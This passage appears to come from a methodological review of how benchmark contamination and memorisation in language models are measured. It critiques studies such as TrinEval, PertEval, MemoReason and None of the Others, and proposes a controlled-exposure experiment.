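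A second check tested whether the models could reproduce the original wording. The models received the first half of each of 180 longer questions and had to complete it, once with the benchmark's name in the prompt and once without it. If they had memorised the questions, the name should have helped. The average overlap with the real ending, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 22.4 with the name and 22.3 without it. Of the 2,160 completions in each condition, only 10 with the name and 4 without it were nearly word for word. Models can fail this kind of test even on texts they have trained on, so the result does not rule out contamination, but it gives no reason to think that the models reconstructed a quarter of the questions from memory.

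The reconstruction test may therefore measure medical knowledge more than memory. A model that has learned which disease connects four drugs is more likely to guess the question and to answer it correctly. Across the twelve models, the correlation between reconstruction rate and accuracy was 0.87, as one would expect if both depended on the same knowledge. Nananukul and Kejriwal point out that contamination could produce the same correlation.

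### Why the groups are not comparable

Both studies group questions by each model's performance on a memory test, not at random, so the groups can also differ in subject, difficulty and how predictable the options are. This is confounding, where a difference that seems to come from one cause may come from another that varies with it.

The two memory tests also favour different questions. Xu and colleagues' test gives higher scores to options that are easy to continue, and the easiest may come from a subject on which small models do little better than guessing. Nananukul and Kejriwal's test gives higher scores to options that point to a particular topic, so it is easier for a model that knows the topic well. The studies could therefore reach opposite results even if memorisation had no effect on accuracy.

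The mix of subjects can matter a lot. Suppose a model takes a test with one hard subject and one easy subject, and has memorised most of the questions in the hard one.

| Subject | Right answers, memorised questions | Right answers, unmemorised questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 240 of 800 (30%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| Easy | 80 of 100 (80%) | 2,800 of 4,000 (70%) |
| Both together | 320 of 900 (36%) | 2,850 of 4,200 (68%) |

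Within each subject, the model does better on the memorised questions, by 5 points in the hard subject and 10 in the easy one. Overall it does 32 points worse on them, because eight in nine memorised questions come from the hard subject and nearly all the unmemorised ones come from the easy subject. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. Averaging the differences within subjects, weighted by the number of memorised questions in each, removes the effect of the mix and gives an advantage of about 5.6 points for the memorised questions.

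This calculation would need the same item lists for Xu and colleagues' data. If a model reproduced the options of every question in moral scenarios, that subject would have no unmemorised questions for comparison. It would then rightly drop out of the calculation, because it could not show how memorisation affects accuracy.

In the medical study, the mix of benchmarks matters much less. The table above pools accuracy across all three benchmarks. Models reconstructed fewer questions from MedMCQA and also answered fewer of them correctly. Based on the published averages for each benchmark, this alone would create an accuracy gap between reconstructed and unreconstructed questions of about 0.8 points with options and 1.4 points without them. Most of the observed gaps of 7.4 and 14.5 points must therefore come from differences between questions in the same benchmark.

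Difficulty is the most likely of these differences. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested for it by comparing different models on the same question, which keeps the difficulty the same. The link between reconstruction and accuracy then almost disappeared. The odds of a correct answer were only 1.07 times as high when a model could reconstruct the question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). Some questions are apparently easier for any model both to reconstruct and to answer.

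Difficulty also complicates another of their comparisons. For each developer, they looked at the questions that only the larger model answered correctly. That model's reconstruction rate on these questions was lower than usual, by 6.5 points on average. They see this as tentative evidence that larger models' advantage does not come from familiarity with the questions. But the smaller model missed all of these questions, so they were probably harder than average, and harder questions are also harder to reconstruct.

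Comparing models on the same question would also be a good check on Xu and colleagues' result. Llama 2 and Mistral could be compared on two sets of questions, those only Llama 2 had memorised and those only Mistral had memorised, to see whether each model did relatively better on its own set. Both sets matter because one model may be better overall. If all three models had memorised nearly the same questions, few would be left for this comparison. A large overlap would fit the idea that the models had copied predictable options, but it could also mean that their training data included the same web pages.

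Analysts can also group questions by difficulty, but the measure of difficulty must not depend on memorisation. If a leaked question looks easy because models remember the answer, comparing it only with other easy questions will hide part of the effect of memorisation. Human exam results, where they exist, would avoid this problem, as would the scores of models trained before the benchmark was published. Neither would reveal every relevant difference between leaked and unleaked questions. For instance, a fact that is common on the web is more likely both to appear in a leaked question and to be known to the model from other sources. The surest way to deal with unmeasured differences is to choose at random which questions a model trains on.

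## Estimating memorisation from the drop in accuracy

Comparing memorised with unmemorised questions is unreliable because the two groups contain different questions. Comparing each question with its own rebuilt version avoids that problem. If a model scores 77.5 per cent on the original items and 70 per cent on the rebuilt ones, the drop of 7.5 points is a simple estimate of how much the model gained from the original wording. The calculation needs only a count of right answers, so unlike F_c and F_m it works for closed models.

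However, the rebuilding can also cause a drop by itself, and a short derivation shows how the two causes combine.

### What the drop measures

Suppose every question has four options. The model can answer a share k of the questions from knowledge, including any whose text it has also stored. It can answer a further share m only from stored text. On the rest it guesses, and a quarter of its guesses are right. Its accuracy on the original items is then:

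k + m + ¼(1 − k − m) = ¼ + ¾(k + m)

After rebuilding, the model can no longer answer a share d of the known questions from knowledge. This is the conversion loss. Of the questions it could answer only from stored text, it can still answer a share r that way, which is the carry-over. It guesses on everything else, so its accuracy on the rebuilt items is:

¼ + ¾[(1 − d)k + rm]

Subtracting the second accuracy from the first gives:

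drop = ¾ × [(1 − r)m + dk]

The factor is ¾ because a model that can no longer find the answer will still guess correctly a quarter of the time. The table shows three cases in which the model can give 60 per cent of the answers without guessing (k = 0.6).

| Case | m | d | r | Original | Rebuilt | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation only | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 77.5% | 70.0% | 7.5 points |
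| Conversion loss only | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 70.0% | 62.5% | 7.5 points |
| Memorisation, half of it carried over | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 77.5% | 73.75% | 3.75 points |

For the first model, dividing the drop by ¾ gives 10 per cent, which is the true share of memorised answers. The same calculation gives 10 per cent for the second model, which has memorised nothing. The third model has memorised as much as the first, but its estimate is only 5 per cent because it still gets half of those answers from stored text.

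The original score does not distinguish these cases, because the analyst does not know k. A model that knows 70 per cent of the answers, has memorised none and loses a seventh of its known answers in the conversion would score 77.5 per cent on the original questions and 70 per cent on the rebuilt ones, the same as the model in the first row.

Models also don't always guess at random. If a model can rule out two of the options, it guesses right half the time and loses less than the formula predicts. If the new version steers it towards a wrong option, it can do worse than chance and lose more. The formula also leaves out hints, which can make the drop negative. Qwen-Max, for example, did better on its rebuilt items than on the originals.

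### Subtracting the drop on unseen questions

New questions written after the model's training data was collected would provide a control, as they would for F_m. The model cannot have memorised them, so m is zero and any drop comes from conversion loss:

drop on unseen questions = ¾ × dk

If d and k are the same in both sets, subtracting the drop on unseen questions from the drop on the benchmark leaves ¾ × (1 − r)m. Suppose the model in the first row also has a conversion loss of 10 per cent. Its accuracy falls from 77.5 to 65.5 per cent on the benchmark, a drop of 12 points, and from 70 to 65.5 per cent on unseen questions of the same difficulty, a drop of 4.5 points. Dividing the difference of 7.5 points by ¾ gives the correct value of 10 per cent for (1 − r)m.

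The control does not correct for memorised answers that carry over to the rebuilt items, because only stored text can cause carry-over. The estimate is therefore a minimum. If the true figure were 10 per cent and half the memorised answers carried over, the estimate would be 5 per cent.

New questions may also be harder than old ones. If the model can answer only 40 per cent of them without guessing, its accuracy falls from 55 to 52 per cent after rebuilding. Subtracting those 3 points from the benchmark drop leaves 9 points, and the estimate rises to 12 per cent. The analyst can correct for this by working out d, the share of non-guessed answers lost in conversion. The model was 30 points above chance on the unseen originals and lost 3 of them, so d is a tenth. On the benchmark, (65.5 − 25) / 75 gives 54 per cent of rebuilt items answered without guessing. Dividing by 0.9 to undo the conversion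 loss gives 60 per cent, the share the model can answer without guessing or using stored text. Correcting the accuracy on the original items for guessing gives 70 per cent, so the model answered the other 10 per cent from stored text.

No such correction is available if d differs between the two sets. As with F_m, the new questions therefore have to resemble the old ones, and the same extractor has to rebuild both sets. Even then, the extractor may have memorised the benchmark questions and produce better triplets for them. Conversion loss would then be larger for the new questions, and the subtraction would remove too much.

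The number of new questions also limits the precision of the estimate. Rebuilding changed Qwen-Max's result on about 9 per cent of its items. At that rate, the margin of error on the drop is about 0.9 points for 4,343 old items and about 2.7 points for 500 new ones. An experiment of this size could detect memorisation that affects a tenth of the items, but it would easily miss memorisation that affects 2 or 3 per cent.

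### An alteration tested on a private exam

The closest published example of such a control is *None of the Others*, in which Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". They did this for 13,346 MMLU questions and 950 questions from UNED-Access 2024, a set of Spanish university entrance exams in 11 subjects. The exam questions were unpublished, so models are unlikely to have trained on them. Professional translators translated each set into the other language, and 16 models answered both sets in English and Spanish without worked examples.

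The table shows the English results for some of the models. The last two columns give the drop as a percentage of the original accuracy.

| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, altered | Relative fall, MMLU | Relative fall, private exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 17% | 10% |
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 27% | 16% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 29% | 28% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 31% | 19% |
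| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 53% | 39% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 86% | 81% |
| Leniachat-Gemma-2B | 32% | 3% | 91% | 93% |
| Average of all 16 | 66% | 30% | 57% | 50% |

Sánchez Salido and colleagues conclude that the models with the largest drops in accuracy are the most likely to be answering from memory. They also interpret the larger average drop on MMLU as a sign of contamination. DeepSeek-R1-70B and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length before answering, lost the least accuracy on MMLU, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost more than half of its accuracy despite having one of the highest original scores.

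The private exam is strong evidence that leaked questions do not explain the whole fall in accuracy. The models had probably never seen its questions, yet their accuracy still fell by half, which is nearly nine-tenths of the relative fall on MMLU. The average fall was 35.6 percentage points on MMLU and 32.3 on the exam, a difference of 3.3 points.

Contamination may explain some of that difference, since 13 of the 16 models had a larger relative fall on MMLU. But the tests also differ in other ways. Some of the exam questions have three options instead of four, so the model has fewer wrong answers to reject. The tests also cover different subjects, and this kind of alteration lowers accuracy much more in some subjects than in others.

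The comparison between languages does not support contamination as the explanation either. Models should have seen the original version of a question more often than its translation, so contamination should make accuracy fall more on the original. On average, accuracy fell slightly more on the translation, contrary to the paper's summary, though the differences are too small to mean much. For MMLU, written in English, the fall was 56.9 per cent in English and 58.4 per cent in Spanish. For the exam, written in Spanish, it was 49.8 per cent in Spanish and 50.2 per cent in English.

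Relative falls also make weak models look robust. Llama 2 lost only 28 per cent of its accuracy on MMLU, but it started just 15 points above chance and ended 4 points above it, so it lost nearly three-quarters of what it could do beyond guessing. Sánchez Salido and colleagues do report the scores themselves with a correction for chance, Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (accuracy − ¼) / ¾

For four-option questions, kappa removes the effect of guessing from the formulas above. It equals k + m on the original items and (1 − d)k + rm on the altered items.

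### Why models avoid "none of the above"

Six of the 16 models scored below 25 per cent on the altered MMLU questions in English. A model that had only lost its memorised answers would guess and score about 25 per cent, so these models must have been avoiding the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models have learned that this kind of option is rarely correct. A model could pick up that habit from exams in general without having memorised any MMLU questions.

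*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes a related explanation, that models choose the option that seems least wrong without checking whether it is right. Suppose "None of the other answers" replaces the correct option in the Mercury question, alongside 225 days, 365 days and 687 days. A model that knows Mercury has the shortest year might pick 225 days because it is the lowest figure. With correct options replaced in this way, every model tested except GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had an accuracy of 48.5 per cent or less.

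*None of the Above, Less of the Right* tested the habit more directly, with 28 models on MMLU. Accuracy fell by 30 to 50 per cent when "None of the above" was the right answer, but changed little when it replaced one of the wrong options. In an earlier study that the paper cites, human students' average score also fell when the option was correct, from 61.4 to 41.8 per cent, a relative fall of about a third.

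The option's wording also mattered. Llama 3 8B chose the correct option 32 per cent of the time when it read "None of the above", but only 13 per cent when it read "Answer not found". Both versions remove the same stored answer, so memorisation of the original questions cannot easily explain the difference.

The most telling result came when the researchers further trained Llama 3 8B on questions from MMLU's separate training set, including some whose answer was "None of the above". Its accuracy on test questions of that kind rose from 28.5 to 57.7 per cent, while its accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at about 63 per cent. The gap between the two formats shrank from 34.7 to 5.9 points. This training should not have made the model forget the test questions, so the format probably caused most of the original gap. The model overcorrected somewhat, since its accuracy fell from 64.1 to 54.7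 per cent when "None of the above" was a wrong option.

Average accuracy fell by 18 per cent in college mathematics and 66 per cent in business ethics, although the paper's summary gives a narrower range across subjects. In mathematics a model can calculate the answer and find that it is not among the options, whereas in ethics it has to compare options that may all be partly right. A difference this large between subjects could easily produce the gap between MMLU and the private exam.

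Models choose the right answer less often when the wrong options are plausible. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested models on lists in which "none of the above" was the only correct choice. Models selected it 93 to 100 per cent of the time when the other choices came from unrelated examples. When the wrong options were written for each question, the rate fell to 79 to 88 per cent on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and to 7 to 37 per cent on cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

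Questions with several defensible options are a further problem. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* describes a study by Suhana Bedi and colleagues that made the same replacement in 100 medical exam questions. A clinician confirmed that "None of the other answers" was the only correct choice in just 68 of them. All six models still did worse on the altered questions, with falls of about 9 per cent to nearly 40 per cent according to PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*, so faulty items don't fully explain the drop. But when 13,346 questions are altered automatically and no expert checks them, many probably no longer have one right answer.

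Replacing the option may also understate memorisation. If the new option has the same letter as the old one, a model that has stored only "the answer is A" will still be right.

### Keeping the knowledge and changing the form

An alteration that leaves both the question and the right answer intact should cause less conversion loss. In *PertEval*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), three of whom later worked on TrinEval, set out to change everything about a question except the knowledge it tests. Their tool rewords the question sentence by sentence, reverses the order of the options, changes their labels, puts the options before the question, and asks for a judgement on each option instead of a single choice. They applied all the changes together to questions from four MMLU subjects.

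GPT-4 Turbo answered 81.3 per cent of the original questions correctly and 59.2 per cent of the altered ones. It answered 55.5 per cent correctly in both forms. Li and colleagues treat that figure as its real knowledge and subtract it from the original score, which gives an overestimate of 25.8 points. This method inflates the result, because a model is less likely to guess right twice than once. A model that knows 60 per cent of the answers and guesses the rest from four options each time would score 70 per cent on either form but get only 62.5 per cent right in both. Guessing alone therefore produces a gap of 7.5 points. The drop from the original to the altered questions, 22.1 points for GPT-4 Turbo, is not inflated in this way.

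Li and colleagues also applied each change separately. Rewording the question, which should disrupt memorised wording the most, lowered the six models' accuracy by an average of 4.1 points. Putting the options first lowered it by 16.4 points, although the wording stayed the same. The new order may also disrupt a memorised sequence, but the difference between the two results suggests that much of the combined drop comes from the unfamiliar layout.

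To check that the changes preserved the knowledge, they looked at questions that all the models had answered correctly. GPT-4 Turbo should have had little trouble with these, and rewording them lowered its accuracy by less than a point. Putting the options first did not lower its accuracy in college mathematics, but lowered it by 11.5 points in world history. These drops show conversion loss fairly directly, although some of these "mastered" questions may be ones that every model had memorised.

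Part of the combined drop came from how GPT-4 Turbo replied. The prompts allowed several choices, and the share of its replies containing both the right option and a wrong one rose from 12 to 21.7 per cent. Li and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised the correct options and could not rule out the others. Switching to judging each option separately could have the same effect, because it encourages the model to accept more than one.

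### Keeping the documents and changing the question

In *LastingBench*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested models on questions about long documents, then used GPT-4o to rephrase the questions while leaving the documents unchanged. On the 2WikiMQA dataset, Qwen3-8B's share of exactly correct answers fell from 83 to 50 per cent, which Fang and colleagues take as a sign of memorisation. But Phi-4's score rose from 63 to 80 per cent on the same rephrased questions, and the average score across the nine models fell by only 3 points. The new wording apparently made the questions easier for some models, so part of Qwen3-8B's fall may also come from the wording.

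Their second test looks at which wrong answer a model gives. They changed each question so that it contradicted the original and should no longer have the same answer. Models could also reply that they did not know. Claude 3 Haiku still gave the old answer to 40 per cent of the changed HotpotQA questions. This is more specific evidence of memorisation than a drop in accuracy, since a confused model would rarely give the old answer by chance. However, the unchanged documents still contain the evidence for that answer, so a model that overlooked the change in the question could have copied the old answer from them.

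### Keeping the structure and changing the facts

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, removed that source by changing the documents too. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on well-known topics and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten versions of every document, replacing the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. The replacement rules kept events in order and made sure totals still added up, so each question required the same steps as before. Fifteen people checked and corrected the material, which took about 200 hours.

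All nine models did worse on the invented versions of questions that required reasoning and whose answers had changed. The average falls were between 6.5 and 8.1 points, and the largest for any model on one type of question was 15.7 points. When the models got an invented version wrong, they gave the real-world answer only 1.0 to 3.2 per cent of the time, which suggests that recalling the real answers instead of reading does not explain most of the fall.

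Familiar content therefore seems to make a text easier to reason about, even when the model does not copy a stored answer, though Tighidet and colleagues did not establish why. So a model can do worse on unfamiliar material without having memorised the familiar questions. This also makes control questions harder to choose, because the conversion could lower accuracy more on new questions about obscure or recent subjects than on old ones about famous subjects. Subtracting the drop on the new questions would then hide some real memorisation.

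Accuracy fell as the share of real names and numbers replaced with invented ones rose towards half, then partly recovered as the rest were replaced. Models appear to have more difficulty with statements that conflict with facts they have learned than with wholly invented ones. The final step of LastingBench rewrites the key evidence to contradict known facts. DeepSeek-V3's score on HotpotQA fell by 30 per cent after that rewriting, and some of the fall may come from the conflict itself.

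### Inconsistent answers to easy questions

A reworded question can change a model's answer even when the task is very easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains new questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture or following a simple rule. The questions come in 136 groups of four closely related versions, which differ in details such as names or the order of clauses. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. The average fell to 85.8 per cent when a model had to answer all four versions correctly on four tries each.

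Among the 12 best models, failing one version of a question only weakly predicted failing the others in its group. In 61 to 85 per cent of the groups where a model made any mistake, all its mistakes were on a single version. A model that lacked the skill the group tests should have failed several versions. The questions were new, so a memorised answer to one version is unlikely to explain this pattern.

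These rates would be lower on ordinary questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. Most of the errors involved pictures, which TrinEval does not use. Even on the text-only groups, the nine best models met the stricter standard only 83 to 97 per cent of the time.

The first version of a question was no more likely than the other three to cause the most failures, so this inconsistency, like the noise between repeated runs, should largely cancel out in the total for a large benchmark. It makes conclusions about single items much less reliable than that total, because a right answer on the original and a wrong one on the rebuilt version can look exactly like memorisation.

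Repeating the same rebuilt item would expose some of this noise, but not a problem with its wording. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version but rarely failed the other three, although reviewers had found nothing wrong with the failed version. An analyst would need to see a model fail several differently worded versions and still answer the original correctly before labelling a single item as memorised.

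## Testing the method on models deliberately trained on the questions

A drop in accuracy is hard to interpret mainly because nobody knows which questions the model saw in training. Researchers can remove that uncertainty by taking two identical copies of a model and training only one on the benchmark. The other copy shows how well the model does without that training. If TrinEval works, the trained copy should beat the other on the original questions but not on the rebuilt ones.

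In an early example of deliberate exposure, *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (2023) trained models on the training sets, test prompts and test questions of several benchmarks. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model trained on 15,000 ordinary examples averaged 42.5 per cent on six benchmarks, while one trained on 10,000 ordinary examples and three copies of every benchmark question averaged 53.3 per cent. But a model trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples averaged 61.2 per cent, so a high score does not show which kind of training produced it.

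In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on benchmark questions to test ways of altering a benchmark. Their study appeared shortly before TrinEval and did not include it, but some of the alterations they tested are similar to TrinEval's.

### Ten models and two kinds of exposure

Sun and colleagues started with 14 models and kept the 10 that passed three contamination tests on every benchmark tested. The tests were Min-K%, a test with a hidden wrong option, and a test of whether a model assigns a higher probability to the published order of the questions than to a shuffled one. The 10 models had 3 to 34 billion parameters.

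This screening is not very reliable, since Min-K% did little better than chance in well-controlled studies. One of the ten models was Vicuna 7B, which Xu and colleagues had chosen because of reported evidence of MMLU contamination. If an "untouched" copy has already memorised some questions, further training on them has less effect, and every alteration looks more resistant than it is.

The five benchmarks included 1,000 MMLU questions, 50 from each of 20 subjects, and RepliQA, a set of questions about fictional people, places and events. RepliQA came out too late for any of the models to have trained on it. GPT-4o produced up to 20 altered versions of each benchmark. Sixteen kept the meaning of the questions, for example by adding typos, replacing words with synonyms or translating them. The other four contained new questions based on the old ones.

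For mild exposure, the researchers mixed three copies of each question with 20,000 general training examples and trained the model on the mixture once. For intensive exposure, they trained it three times on the benchmark alone. The model therefore saw each question three times in both conditions, but with more text between repetitions under mild exposure. Accuracy on the original MMLU questions rose by an average of 6.9 points after mild exposure and 8.8 points after intensive exposure.

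### Fidelity and resistance

Earlier studies mostly compared overall accuracy before and after an alteration. Sun and colleagues instead compare results item by item. They record each result as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and use H for the share of items on which two lists of results differ (the normalised Hamming distance). The two scores are:

fidelity = 1 − H(untouched copy on original items, untouched copy on altered items)

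resistance = 1 − H(untouched copy on altered items, exposed copy on altered items)

The table gives invented results for ten items.

| Copy and version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched, original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Untouched, altered | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Exposed, altered | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 60% |

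The first two rows differ on items 5 to 8, which gives a fidelity of 0.6. The last two differ on items 4 and 9, which gives a resistance of 0.8. Accuracy is the same in every row, so comparing only totals would hide these differences and make the alteration appear to have worked perfectly.

Even an alteration that doesn't change what the questions test would rarely have a fidelity of 1, because models guess. Suppose a model knows 60 per cent of the answers and makes a fresh guess among four options on the rest. Two guesses at the same item are both right one time in 16 and both wrong nine times in 16, so the results match 62.5 per cent of the time. Fidelity is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.625, or 0.85.

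Resistance also includes changes unrelated to leaked questions. After mild exposure, 11.8 per cent of the results on the original MMLU questions changed. Since accuracy rose by 6.9 points, about 9.4 per cent of the questions must have gone from wrong to right and 2.4 per cent from right to wrong. Memorised answers can hardly explain the changes from right to wrong. A third copy, trained only on the 20,000 general examples, would have shown how much further training changes the results without the leaked questions.

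### Results on MMLU

The table shows some of the alterations. ITD adds a relevant scenario and rewords both the question and the options. MPA does the same, then adds a wrong option and changes the order.

| Alteration | Fidelity | Resistance, mild exposure | Resistance, intensive exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Irrelevant text before the question | 0.948 | 0.885 | 0.860 |
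| Synonyms in the question | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| New sentence structure in the question | 0.910 | 0.882 | 0.858 |
| Reworded options | 0.856 | 0.884 | 0.863 |
| Options in a new order | 0.814 | 0.891 | 0.868 |
| ITD | 0.836 | 0.899 | 0.877 |
| MPA | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| New questions that test analysis | 0.666 | 0.970 | 0.964 |
| New questions that test recall and basic ideas | 0.655 | 0.971 | 0.965 |

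Light edits kept fidelity above 0.9 but barely improved resistance, while heavier changes improved it but lowered fidelity. None of the 20 alterations scored well on both measures, and none of the 16 that kept the meaning was significantly more resistant than the original questions on all five benchmarks.

Low fidelity sometimes reflected a real fault in the rewritten question. When MPA rewrote "At what age can you vote?" from TruthfulQA, it added that the question was about the United States, which made the original answer wrong. In another case, GPT-4o wrote a new question about moral philosophy and marked the wrong option as correct.

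Resistance may also be high because the new questions are easy. Both copies would then answer nearly all of them correctly, and resistance would be close to 1. Fidelity would roughly equal the untouched copy's accuracy on the original questions, and 0.66 is a plausible accuracy for models of this size. Interpreting resistance therefore requires knowing the untouched copy's accuracy on the new questions.

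### What the similar alterations suggest about triplets

Of these alterations, changing the sentence structure is the most similar to triplet rebuilding because it rearranges the question and leaves the options alone, but it did not improve resistance to mild exposure. Clean-Eval, another of the alterations, changes the sentence structure and also uses synonyms and translates the item into Chinese and back. Its resistance scores, 0.886 after mild exposure and 0.861 after intensive exposure, were also close to those for the unaltered questions.

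TrinEval changes the layout more than either of these, but it usually keeps more of the wording than Clean-Eval. This suggests that its resistance on MMLU would be only slightly better than the original items'. Rewording only the question or only the options had little effect, while ITD, which changes both, did somewhat better, perhaps because a model can recognise an item from whichever part stays the same. That would be a problem for TrinEval, which keeps the options. However, its labelled fields might disrupt recall in a way that none of the tested alterations did.

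The RepliQA results show the effect of exposure more clearly, because the models could answer hardly any of the questions before being trained on them. Yi-1.5-34B gained 92.9 points from intensive exposure, so it had started at 7.1 per cent or less. After mild exposure, 29.1 per cent of the ten models' results on the original questions changed. The figure was 22.4 per cent, about three-quarters as large, when the questions had a new sentence structure, and only 3.4 per cent when they were in Chinese.

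Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the test is for. TrinEval is meant to count it as capability when a model has learned an invented fact and not just the item's text. The resistance score, however, counts every change after exposure against the alteration. A fair test of TrinEval therefore has to show whether the exposed copy has learned the fact or only recognises the item.

### Detecting questions that are known to have leaked

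Deliberately training a model on benchmark questions can also show how well a test detects memorisation. In *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) chose 600 questions that a model had answered incorrectly and whose text it predicted unusually poorly. They trained the model on 300 of them for ten rounds, then checked whether several tests could distinguish those questions from the other 300. They did this with four models and two benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag. In HellaSwag, a model has to choose the best continuation of a text.

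They report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged questions that had leaked) and recall (the share of leaked questions that the test flagged). Half of the questions had leaked, so flagging every question would give an F1 of 66.7 per cent.

- The first test shows the model only the last seven words of the question and flags the item if it still answers correctly. On MMLU, its F1 was 50.5 to 68.6 per cent, mostly worse than flagging everything.
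- Another test flags an item if the model finds the original order of the options more probable than any other. Its F1 was 78.6 to 85.1 per cent, and a cheaper version that compares only two options at a time reached 82.7 to 86.6 per cent.
- The n-gram test asks the model to generate the options and flags the item if it closely reproduces at least one. Its F1 was 81.9 to 88.2 per cent on MMLU and 96.0 to 100 per cent on HellaSwag.

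The n-gram test is a more lenient version of Xu and colleagues' extraction test, so its success is encouraging, but these conditions were favourable. The researchers tuned the test's threshold on the same experiments, and ten rounds of training leave a strong trace. They also excluded every question the model could already answer, and those questions are the most likely to distort F_m.

The test also produced many false positives in the moral scenarios subject, probably because its questions all share the same options. This supports the suspicion that the subject inflated Xu and colleagues' count of memorised questions.

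Hidayat and colleagues then ran the n-gram test on all of MMLU. They removed 6,547 of its 14,042 questions (46.6 per cent) because at least one model triggered the test and answered correctly. Models scored lower on the remaining questions, and the researchers interpret these scores as more realistic. But removing questions because models got them right tends to lower scores whether or not the models had memorised anything.

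Models often failed to answer questions that had leaked. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered only 51.2 per cent of the MMLU questions that the test flagged as leaked for that model. A model can store the options without storing which one is correct, so F_m can be high even when memorisation has not raised the score.

### Questions that the exposed copy has not seen

Training a model on some benchmark questions can also improve its performance on others, so comparing it with a copy that was not trained on them is not enough to isolate memorisation. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, accuracy rose from 66.0 per cent to 87.9 per cent on the training half and 87.3 per cent on the other half, so almost none of the gain came from remembering particular questions. On MBPP, a programming benchmark, accuracy rose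 from 46.4 per cent to 63.0 per cent on the training half but only to 48.8 per cent on the other half, so most of that gain was specific to the training questions.

Training on reworded MBPP questions instead raised accuracy to 55.1 per cent on the seen half and 53.6 per cent on the unseen half. Rewording may make a model less likely to memorise individual questions and more likely to learn the type of task. The training examples also contained worked solutions by a stronger model, so the trained model may have learned a method as well as answers.

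Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, found much less improvement on unseen questions. They trained pairs of models with one or eight billion parameters from scratch on 100 or 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair had questions from MMLU and other benchmarks scattered through its training data. They randomly assigned each question to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. On some benchmarks a single appearance raised accuracy, but accuracy generally did not improve on questions that had not appeared.

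On WinoGrande, where a model chooses the right word for a gap in a sentence, models did worse on questions they had seen in a different format than on questions they had never seen. In a separate experiment, a model trained on paraphrases of MMLU questions could not answer the originals. If seeing a question also hurts performance on its rebuilt version, the drop in accuracy will overstate how much the model gained from memorisation.

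### An experiment for TrinEval

Xu and colleagues did not test TrinEval on models deliberately trained on the questions. Such a test would start with new or private questions, so that no model could already have been trained on them. After rebuilding the questions with TrinEval, researchers would randomly divide the surviving items into halves A and B. They would train one copy of a model on A, a second on B, and a third on the same number of unrelated multiple-choice questions. Only one of the first two copies would have been trained on any given item, so differences in difficulty between the halves would cancel out.

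Each copy would answer the original items, the rebuilt items and a new question about each fact. For the Mercury item, the new question could be "Which planet has a year of 88 days?", with other planets as the options. The table shows invented results.

| Version | Accuracy on seen items | Accuracy on unseen items | Gain from exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 62% | 18 points |
| Rebuilt | 65% | 59% | 6 points |

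Accuracy on the seen items drops by 15 points after rebuilding. Subtracting the 3-point drop on the unseen items gives an estimated gain from exposure of 12 points, but the true gain is 18. The other 6 points, a third of the gain, remain after rebuilding. Comparison with control questions alone would not reveal them.

If exposure also raises accuracy on the new questions by about 6 points, the model has probably learned the facts, and TrinEval correctly counts the answers as capability. If accuracy on the new questions doesn't rise, the original 6-point gain probably carried over from stored text.

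With 2,000 seen and 2,000 unseen items, the margin of error on each gain would be about 3 points, so the carry-over in this example could be from roughly a sixth to a half. Combining the results from the copies trained on A and B would narrow the range.

Further versions of the experiment would vary the exposure:

- Repetition: some items would appear once and others 4, 16 or 64 times, since a sound measure of memorisation should generally rise with the number of appearances.
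- Answer key: leaving it out for some items should raise F_m without raising accuracy much.
- Paraphrases: some items would appear only in reworded form, because Xu and colleagues note that developers increasingly train on reformulated text.
- Triplets: some items would appear only in rebuilt form, to measure the damage if the rebuilt benchmark leaks.

The main outcomes would be fairly easy to interpret.

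| Result | Meaning for TrinEval |
|---|---|
| The untouched model's results differ little more between the two forms than between repeated runs of the original | Supports it, since conversion changes little |
| Exposure raises accuracy on the originals but not on the rebuilt items | Supports it, since rebuilding removes the advantage |
| Exposure helps equally on both forms but not on new questions about the same facts | Counts against it, since stored text survives the rebuilding |
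| F_m is higher for seen than unseen items, even among those the model already knew | Supports F_m as a measure of memorisation |
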